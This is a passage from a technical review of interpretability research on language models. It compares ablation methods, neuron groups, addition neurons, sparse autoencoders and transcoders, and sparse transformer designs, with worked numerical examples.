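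Cumulative ablation also supports the idea that combining layers distorted the relationship Morcos and colleagues found between selectivity and damage. When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, removing the least informative ones often did more harm than removing units at random. Removing the most informative units usually did the most harm when they ranked each layer separately. First-layer units rank lowest in the whole network, so they are removed first, although later layers depend on them. The layer-by-layer result held for networks with ReLUs but was unclear for networks with sigmoids and for those trained with batch normalisation.

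Ranking units one at a time can miss units that are informative only in combination. Suppose that two units are each on for a random half of the images, and that an image shows a cat if and only if exactly one of them is on. Together the units determine the class, but a ranking by individual information would put both at the bottom because neither carries any information about the class alone.

### Layers that make up for a loss

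Duplicate units exist before any removal, but removing part of a language model can also change what the remaining parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect on the score of the model's top word and by its total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later layers.

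For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also changes the input to later layers. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the top word than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

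Some late feed-forward layers contributed to the recovery in a different way. They normally lower the score of the top word, and they lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped supporting it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. If a layer directly adds 5 to a word's score, ablating it would then lower the score by only

5 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.5

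Earlier researchers had seen backup attention heads in GPT-2 and suspected dropout was the cause, because it trains a network to cope with missing parts. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ordinary training sometimes breaks components and so favours networks that can cope with the loss.

They ablated whole layers, not single neurons, and only on factual prompts. Their results make it plausible that later layers hide the effect of removing one neuron, but don't show how often this happens. They also point out that neurons in the late feed-forward layers can be difficult to label, because if a neuron responds to the prediction the model is about to make, its activation may have no clear relation to the text.

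### The value that replaces an activation

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. Besides zero and the mean, McGrath and colleagues describe two options. Noise ablation uses the unit's activation on a slightly corrupted version of the input. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on a different input and averages the effects over many such inputs.

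To see how these choices differ, suppose that a unit's activation h is 2 on half of inputs and 6 on the other half, and that two later units compute ReLU(h − 5) and ReLU(1 − h). On the current input, h is 6.

| Replacement | h | ReLU(h − 5) | ReLU(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled | 2 or 6 | 0.5 on average | 0 |

The last unit is never active in normal use, but zero ablation switches it on, which could change the network's answer. Mean ablation avoids this here, but it sets the ablated unit to 4, a value it never takes. It also puts the first of the later units at 0, when its true average is 0.5.

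McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation the most principled choice, because the network has produced every inserted value itself. They used activations from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied considerably between them, so a single replacement would be unreliable. An activation that is normal for the unit may still not fit the rest of the current input, so this method may still put the network in an unfamiliar state.

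Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in ReLU networks. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zero ablation did less damage in networks trained with dropout, which sets units to zero during training, but mean ablation sometimes did less damage in networks trained instead with a penalty on large weights. Arora and colleagues mainly use mean ablation for their circuits of neurons.

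### A search for groups of neurons

Cumulative ablation needs a ranking, and most rankings score each unit separately. Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that matter on the same prompts, without deciding in advance what the neurons should do. They searched Llama-3.1-8B as follows:

1. Run ten million prompts through the model, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each, score every feed-forward neuron by |h · ∂ log p/∂h|, where h is its activation and p is the probability of the model's top next word. This estimates how strongly the neuron influences the prediction.
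2. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
3. Build a co-occurrence graph, which links two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies predict. If one neuron is listed for 1 per cent of prompts and another for 2 per cent, chance alone would bring them together on about 2,000 of the ten million.
4. Use an algorithm that finds tightly linked clusters to divide the graph into groups, at six levels of detail. Keep groups of up to 128 neurons.

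They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than a fifth of the prompts. They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts, comparing the model's probabilities for the next token before (p) and after (q) an ablation. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w, and D is 0 if the ablation doesn't change the probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and the first has a probability of 0.8, an ablation that lowers this probability to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.09, and one that lowers it to 0.2 gives 0.83.

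A group explains a prediction within a set of layers if it passes three tests:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Divergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The third test is needed because, if the feed-forward neurons in a layer make no difference to a prediction, keeping any group of them and removing the rest will trivially preserve the prediction. Even a group that passes is sufficient only within the chosen layers, because the attention layers and all other feed-forward layers keep working normally.

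### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group of neurons raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel sound after the article "an". Six of its neurons are each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top word is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Removing the six neurons changes the top word to "crucial", which fits the meaning but is ungrammatical after "an".

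Shilov and colleagues tested the six units on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they sampled without checking whether the group mattered for those prompts. The intact model gave its top word an average probability of 0.57.

| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
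| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers was nearly enough to preserve the prediction. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing only the six selected neurons did more damage than also removing nearly everything else in their layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons promote words that suit the sentence but not the preceding article. Removing the six selected neurons changed little on a minority of prompts, including one that ended in "to give you an", where the phrase itself suggests "example".

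To see how the six neurons function together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the group passed its tests. They removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, then tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six.

| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
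| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the other five members are removed, yet removing it alone from the full group makes almost no difference. Someone who tested the six by removing one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

The other five neurons come before layer 14, so removing the neuron there can't change their activations. They must already be supplying enough of the signal for later layers to use, which makes them partial duplicates rather than backups that switch on when needed. Removing an earlier neuron in the group could also change the activations of later ones, and the published results don't separate this effect from duplication.

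### A group with one critical neuron

This kind of redundancy is not universal. Another group, with seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model predicts "Delta" at the next mention of the file, but without the group it predicts "location".

Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised this group's average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The researchers had again first removed the neurons outside the group from its layers, except the always-on ones, so the result shows that no other member can replace this neuron. In the intact model, neurons outside the group might have partly compensated for its loss. The same procedure strengthens the evidence for redundancy in the "an" group, because that group tolerated the loss of any one member even with those outside neurons removed.

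### How many predictions the groups explain

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3 per cent of the test prompts. Coverage fell to 8.7 per cent when a single group had to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3 per cent for twelve layers. Groups of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7 per cent of prompts for at least one layer.

Some of these groups could pass by chance, because there are thousands of them and each is tested on many combinations of its layers. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups in a separate run with one million prompts, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered about 3 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real ones. Nearly a third of the coverage might therefore not depend on finding neurons that belong together, perhaps because a single influential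 neuron can sometimes account for a layer's whole contribution.

The same run tested other ways of choosing neurons in the first step. Ranking them by activation alone gave groups that covered 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. How strongly a neuron responds to a text is apparently not a reliable sign of whether the next word depends on that neuron.

The groups mostly handle small, frequent tasks. A language model sorted the groups from one level of detail by type. It classed 42 per cent as handling common phrases, such as "each other", and 20 per cent as suppressing a particular word, such as "fraction". Only 4 per cent involved retrieval or computation. Grammar accounted for 3 per cent of these groups but 15 per cent of the prompts they explained. The researchers caution that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

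The other 90 per cent of prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the groups involved. The search covers only the last token, so it can't find neurons that act earlier in the text. It also assigns each neuron to only one group at each level of detail, although a neuron could take part in several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues add that their method finds frequent behaviours more easily, which may exaggerate how much small groups specialise in them. All of their tests use zero ablation in one model, and they don't report whether the groups would pass if activations were replaced with means or resampled values instead.

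### The addition neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a group of units by starting from a task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B plain sums and questions about weekdays, hours and months, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model answers this question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, the model often output the sum and never a month.

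They located the neurons that do the adding in two steps. First, they trained a small set of directions in the residual stream, just after layer 18, to carry the answer. If one copies the values along these directions from one question to another, the model should give the first question's answer. Next, they calculated how much of each layer-18 neuron's output falls within these directions:

ω = ‖Rᵀv‖ / ‖v‖

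Here v holds the neuron's output weights and the columns of R are the learned directions. For plain addition there were 16 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it. All but one of the neurons that passed for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
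|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2 per cent of the layer, and keeping only them preserves most of its contribution. They are less clearly necessary, since the model still answers between a quarter and a half of the questions correctly without them. Other neurons, or later layers that compensate, could produce those correct answers. The threshold probably excluded some relevant neurons, because the errors when only the 28 remain come mostly from sums of large numbers.

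These neurons divide the work instead of repeating it. As the sum increases, each one's activation rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Those with a period of 10 together indicate the last digit, for instance, and two with a period of 2 indicate whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The effect is small but specific, and a test of overall accuracy could easily miss it.

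Setting a unit to zero isn't always an extreme change. The addition neurons' activations swing between positive and negative, so zero lies within their normal range. Reversing the sign of all 28 neurons' activations was far more destructive than zeroing them, and reduced accuracy on plain sums to 3 per cent.

Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their scoring method. The 40 layer-18 neurons with the highest average scores on plain sums included 17 of the 28, and for weekdays the top 40 included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had found. The two papers share several authors but select neurons differently, one by output weights and the other by estimated influence on the prediction. The wider search, which used no list of tasks, also produced an addition group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19.

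## Units compared with learned features

Small groups of neurons can account for some grammar and addition in a language model, but other directions in the model's activations might explain the same behaviours with fewer or clearer parts. Comparing neurons with random directions is too weak a test of this. A stronger test compares them with directions that a second network learns from the model's activations. Many researchers adopted these learned features because they expected them to separate what neurons mix together. Early comparisons clearly favoured the learned features, but several from 2025 and 2026 did not.

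### How the second network learns features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gave each feature i a vector of input weights eᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1. If x lists the layer's activations, the autoencoder computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

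x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, x̂ is the reconstruction, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The dictionary usually has several times more features than the layer has units.

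The two-unit layer from the discussion of superposition shows what the penalty does. Its features A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder could rebuild the activations (0.71, 0.71) from C alone at a strength of 1, or from A and B at 0.71 each. Both are exact, but the second has a total strength of 1.42, so training favours C. If A and B are both present at a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 1), and using C alone at 1.41 still gives a lower total strength than using A and B. The autoencoder would then activate C even though C is absent. Its sparse description of the activations is therefore right only if the network's features are sparse enough.

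A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation instead of describing the result. Each of its features has a key and a value, as a feed-forward neuron does. Many newer autoencoders and transcoders replace the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only the K strongest features.

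### Why the learned features looked better

Bricken and his colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained autoencoders on eight billion samples of the neurons' activations and examined a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when it is highly active. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction gives sizeable weights to 27 neurons. A new autoencoder found a very similar feature (correlation 0.91) in a second copy of the transformer, trained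 from different random weights.

To compare typical cases, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it responded to. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

A language model also wrote explanations of features and neurons, then judged from each explanation alone whether the feature or neuron promotes a given word. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test is particularly informative because the autoencoder is trained without information about how the activations affect the output.

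The comparison was fair to the neurons in one respect, since it used their activations before the output matrix. But the layer had only 512 neurons to handle all kinds of text, which made single neurons unusually likely to respond to several unrelated things. The features also captured less of the layer than the neurons, which together make up the whole layer. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

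### Neurons on a benchmark for autoencoders

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) evaluates ordinary feed-forward neurons in five language models using SAEBench, a set of tests that other researchers built for sparse autoencoders. It treats each neuron as if it were a learned feature. In one version, it keeps only the ten highest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The paper also tests feed-forward layers with random weights.

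The table gives four of the scores for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The explanation score measures how well a language model can use a written summary of a feature to predict whether it is active. The probing score measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect properties such as sentiment. "Splitting" measures how much a simple concept is scattered over several features, so a lower score is better. The last column measures how well one can separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession.

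| | Explanation | Probing | Splitting | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.041 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues saw no substantial difference between neurons and autoencoders, because the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs and settings. The random weights in the bottom row make this weaker evidence for neurons. They almost match the neurons on splitting and beat the autoencoder, so a low splitting score doesn't show that features are meaningful. They also come within 0.03 of the trained neurons on probing. Even a random network represents different words by different vectors, and a classifier can detect many properties from the words alone.

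The explanation score slightly favours the trained networks. The autoencoder is 0.103 above the random layer, all neurons together are 0.031 above it, and the ten strongest neurons are 0.093 above it. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the ten strongest neurons also closed most of the gap to the autoencoder. Weak activations therefore seem to make a neuron hard to describe. They are still useful, though, because dropping them lowered the probing score in both models. The stated margins on the explanation score are about ±0.24 to ±0.28, wider than the gap between the autoencoder and random weights, so the benchmark is too noisy to establish that two methods are equally good.

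The autoencoder's advantage is clearest on the separation score, although Ye and colleagues call that measure highly unstable. In Llama, the autoencoder scored 0.219, while the neurons (0.048) did no better than random weights (0.053). Every method did badly on a test of changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others. In these two layers, none changed the intended fact in more than about 1 per cent of attempts.

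One of the researchers also looked at the ten texts that most activated each neuron or feature, without knowing which group it came from. He found a clear pattern in 14 of 50 neurons, 18 of 50 neurons limited to the strongest activations, 15 of 50 autoencoder features and 27 of 50 transcoder features. Neurons and autoencoder features were about equally readable, with no clear pattern in about 70 per cent of each. The transcoder's lead came mainly from features for surface patterns such as a particular word. This was one person's judgement of top examples, so it gives little evidence about weaker activations.

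### What autoencoders find in random networks

The random-weight row is a control for neurons, but learned features need the same control. Ye and colleagues cite separate work in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers also produced features that looked interpretable. If a method finds such features in an untrained network, then finding them in a trained network doesn't by itself show that the network learned them.

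Bricken and colleagues had tried something similar by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their trained transformer. They trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model and found many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". They could not explain others, which were active on arbitrary-looking parts of code or mathematical text. They concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the words in the data alone would produce.

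The two findings are compatible. A feature that is active only on the word "nature" would get an excellent explanation score, but it might only reflect that each word enters the network as its own vector. A score based on activations can't distinguish such a feature from one the network learned to compute. Evidence about a feature's effect on the output is harder to get from a random network, so the difference between 74 and 58 per cent on promoted words is a better argument for learned features than most of the activation scores.

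### Circuits of about 200 neurons

We can compare neurons with learned features by how readable they are, or by how many it takes to reproduce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues made the second comparison for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked the neurons or features by estimated influence on 300 training pairs per template, kept the top k as a circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

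Let m be the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. The researchers set everything outside the circuit to its mean activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the result with all the candidate units at their means. Suppose the intact model's m is 4, m_none is 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 3.8. Its faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed and everything else kept. If m then falls to 0.6, completeness is 0.1/3.5, or 0.03. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

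Two changes made neurons competitive with autoencoder features. The first was to measure neurons before the layer's output matrix. Circuits built from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the layer's output, which earlier comparisons had used. The output matrix could explain the difference, because it spreads each neuron's contribution over all 4,096 of this model's output coordinates. To include one neuron's contribution, a circuit built from the output would need a large share of those coordinates instead of a single neuron.

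The second was a better estimate of each neuron's influence. The standard method is integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons. Here it starts from the neuron's activation on a contrasting sentence instead of from zero. It needs several passes through the model and is noisy in deep networks. With it, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass. It computes

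influence = (v − v′) × slope of m

where v and v′ are the neuron's activations on the real and the contrasting sentence, and the slope is how fast m changes with the activation. RelP takes this slope from a version of the model in which some quantities stay fixed. These include the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of each nonlinearity.

Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies a number x by s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = −1.28, the output is −0.28 but the curve is flat, so multiplying x by the ordinary slope of 0 would give x no credit. RelP treats s(x) as a constant, 0.22, which makes the slope 0.22 and credits x with the full output of −0.28. RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two signals. If signals of 3 and 4 produce 12, slope times value would credit each with 12, for a total of 24, and halving brings the total back to 12.

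With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with the autoencoder. RelP was used only to choose which neurons to keep. The scores were measured on the original model, so RelP's simplifications can't have inflated them. Neurons also did well when they were ranked using single sentences rather than contrasting pairs.

The comparison even helped the autoencoder by letting it include its reconstruction error, everything about the activations that its features fail to capture, in the circuit. However, agreement in four templates requires the model to track little more than whether one noun is singular or plural. A set of 200 neurons is also small only relative to the model's 458,752. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that circuits of this size have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Tracing the connections makes interpretation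 harder still, because a circuit with over 80 per cent faithfulness needed about 100,000 of them.

They also traced how a version of the model trained for conversation names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires identifying Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. The method found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected from the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states.

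One neuron in layer 23 had the label "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Rescaling this neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. The groups of neurons matched those that other researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. However, the 23 neurons in the diagram were hand-picked and made up less than a tenth of the full set, so the diagram leaves out most of what the method identified.

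### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoders give similar circuits, they may represent the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the weights of 13 published transcoders with those of the neurons they imitate. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both its key and its value closely match those of one neuron. They counted a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

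The table shows results for four sizes of Gemma 3. The first two columns of figures are for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and require a cosine similarity above 0.6. The last two are averages across half of the layers and require a similarity above 0.7.

| Model size | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations | Share of activations, earlier half | Share of activations, later half |
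|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for many of its activations, because they are active more than ten times as often as the other features. In the later half of a small Qwen model, however, they made up only 14 per cent of activations.

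Ye and colleagues had compared a transcoder with neurons in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and reached what looks like the opposite result. Only 3.2 per cent of the transcoder's features had a value whose similarity to some neuron's value was above 0.9, and 66 per cent had no similarity above 0.3 to any neuron's. But they used a stricter threshold and an earlier layer, and they counted every feature equally, whether it is active on one token in a hundred or one in a million. Most features in a dictionary can be unlike any neuron even if the most frequently active ones are copies of neurons.

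Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the features that are not copies of neurons reflect the model. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, changing only the random starting weights. With a million features per transcoder, about 22,000 recurred in the second run. This is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer when each is counted once per sign. Nearly half of the recurring features were neuron features, and the proportion was higher in transcoders with fewer features.

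This result depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own activation threshold, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 of the 262,000 were neuron features. Most of the recurring features therefore don't match a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what they are.

A second test used the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of a layer's output changes when each coordinate of its input changes slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. Neuron features alone reached the same figure, while all the non-neuron features together reached only 0.05. The strongest neurons, taken directly from the layer, did better than the transcoder. This suggests that the non-neuron features add little to an account of how the layer responds to small changes, though this may not hold for larger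 changes.

The number of copies also depends on initialization. Initializing each feature's key near a neuron's key raised the share of keys that resembled a neuron's from 11 to 92 per cent, and the transcoder reached the same error sooner. Very different dictionaries can evidently approximate a layer about equally well, so a low error doesn't show that a dictionary's features are the model's own.

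In transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, most of the features that contribute to sums match the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. Removing the matching features lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

### Where neurons fall short

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested gated neurons by showing a language model ten passages that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, then asking it which neuron a new passage belonged to. Neurons scored as well as transcoder features only when the passages came from their strongest activations.

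A possible reason is that a transcoder can reproduce a neuron's clear responses and leave out unclear ones. A typical neuron feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron, even when the researchers counted only the neuron's stronger activations. Leaving out the unclear responses makes the feature easier to label, but the label then covers less of what the neuron does.

Neurons did better as a simplified replacement for the layer. Keeping only the few dozen strongest neurons at each token badly damaged the model's predictions, but adding a trained linear correction reduced the damage to less than transcoders caused. The neurons still reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than the transcoders did, which suggests that some of what a transcoder reconstructs hardly affects the prediction. The test favours neurons, because the correction was partly trained to preserve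 predictions and the paper describes no such adjustment for the transcoders. Some of the transcoders scored higher than neurons on a separate measure of how much of a prediction an attribution graph explains.

Neurons fail most clearly on word pairs. For each of 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", the researchers looked for the single feature or neuron that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it did for 75.6 per cent of the selected transcoder features and none of the selected neurons.

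Yet a classifier that used eight neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly. As with the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the neurons carry the information only in combination. This also shows that probing scores can be misleading. On 113 other detection tasks, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested, but a neuron can predict a property without responding mainly to it.

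Transcoders vary too. A Qwen transcoder trained with a special method matched 21.7 per cent of the pairs and an ordinary one matched 2.6 per cent, although both detected the pairs equally well. In another case, a prompt about the Russian word for "red" activated three Gemma neurons that each had several meanings, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red. Here the learned features seem to separate meanings that the neurons mix, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

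### Models with cleaner neurons by design

Researchers can try to train networks whose neurons don't mix meanings, instead of separating the meanings after training. In an early attempt, *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) replaced the usual nonlinearity with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax value. Inputs of 3 and 1 become about 2.64 and 0.12, so the strongest neuron suppresses the others. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out that SoLU doesn't guarantee neurons with single meanings, and that *Softmax Linear Units* itself warned that lower activations can hide a neuron's other meanings instead of removing them.

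Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but they gave up on sparse architectures because neurons could still have several meanings. They illustrated this with four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for one context, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore pushes the neuron toward two meanings, even though there is no superposition. The example depends on a shortage of neurons, since four neurons could cover the four contexts separately.

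The Sparse Transformer avoids that shortage by making its layers very wide. Each of its five layers has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, and only the eight most active at each token keep their activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained it on short children's stories. They then had a language model describe 100 random neurons and use each description to distinguish texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't.

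| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary, same prediction error | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 56.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Making an ordinary layer 32 times wider made its neurons only a little easier to describe, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason they are hard to describe. Limiting the number of active neurons helped much more, but the model then needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary one to predict equally well. On 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95 per cent of the probability of the model's answer, and the median was 12. These results all come from a tiny model trained on simple text.

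Weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, are sparse in a different way, because training forces most of the connections between units to zero. Korznikov and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as compact enough to inspect, but stress that limiting the number of connections is different from limiting the number of active neurons. A neuron with few inputs could still be active on many kinds of text.

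Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, divide a feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts of 704 neurons each, and uses eight of them per token. On the word-pair test, 20.1 per cent of the best neurons in these experts had the pair in their top example, compared with almost none in the ordinary models. Arora and colleagues had suggested that newer architectures might favour sparser neurons. But Korznikov and colleagues cite 2026 work that found that the active units in such models are still polysemantic.

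Shilov and colleagues report further evidence from Tigges and colleagues (2026), who found that computation in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was sparse in the neuron basis. Short descriptions based on the circuits around a neuron could predict its strong activations, and the success in the sorting test also concerned strong activations.

The neurons of the Sparse Transformer are known and mostly readable, so they can be used to check learned features. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its layers, giving both the right number of features and the right number of active ones. For each neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar value. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The nearest of 8,192 random vectors would score about 0.24, so both had learned something about the neurons. But a similarity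 of 0.709 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the layer was built to be as easy to decompose as possible.
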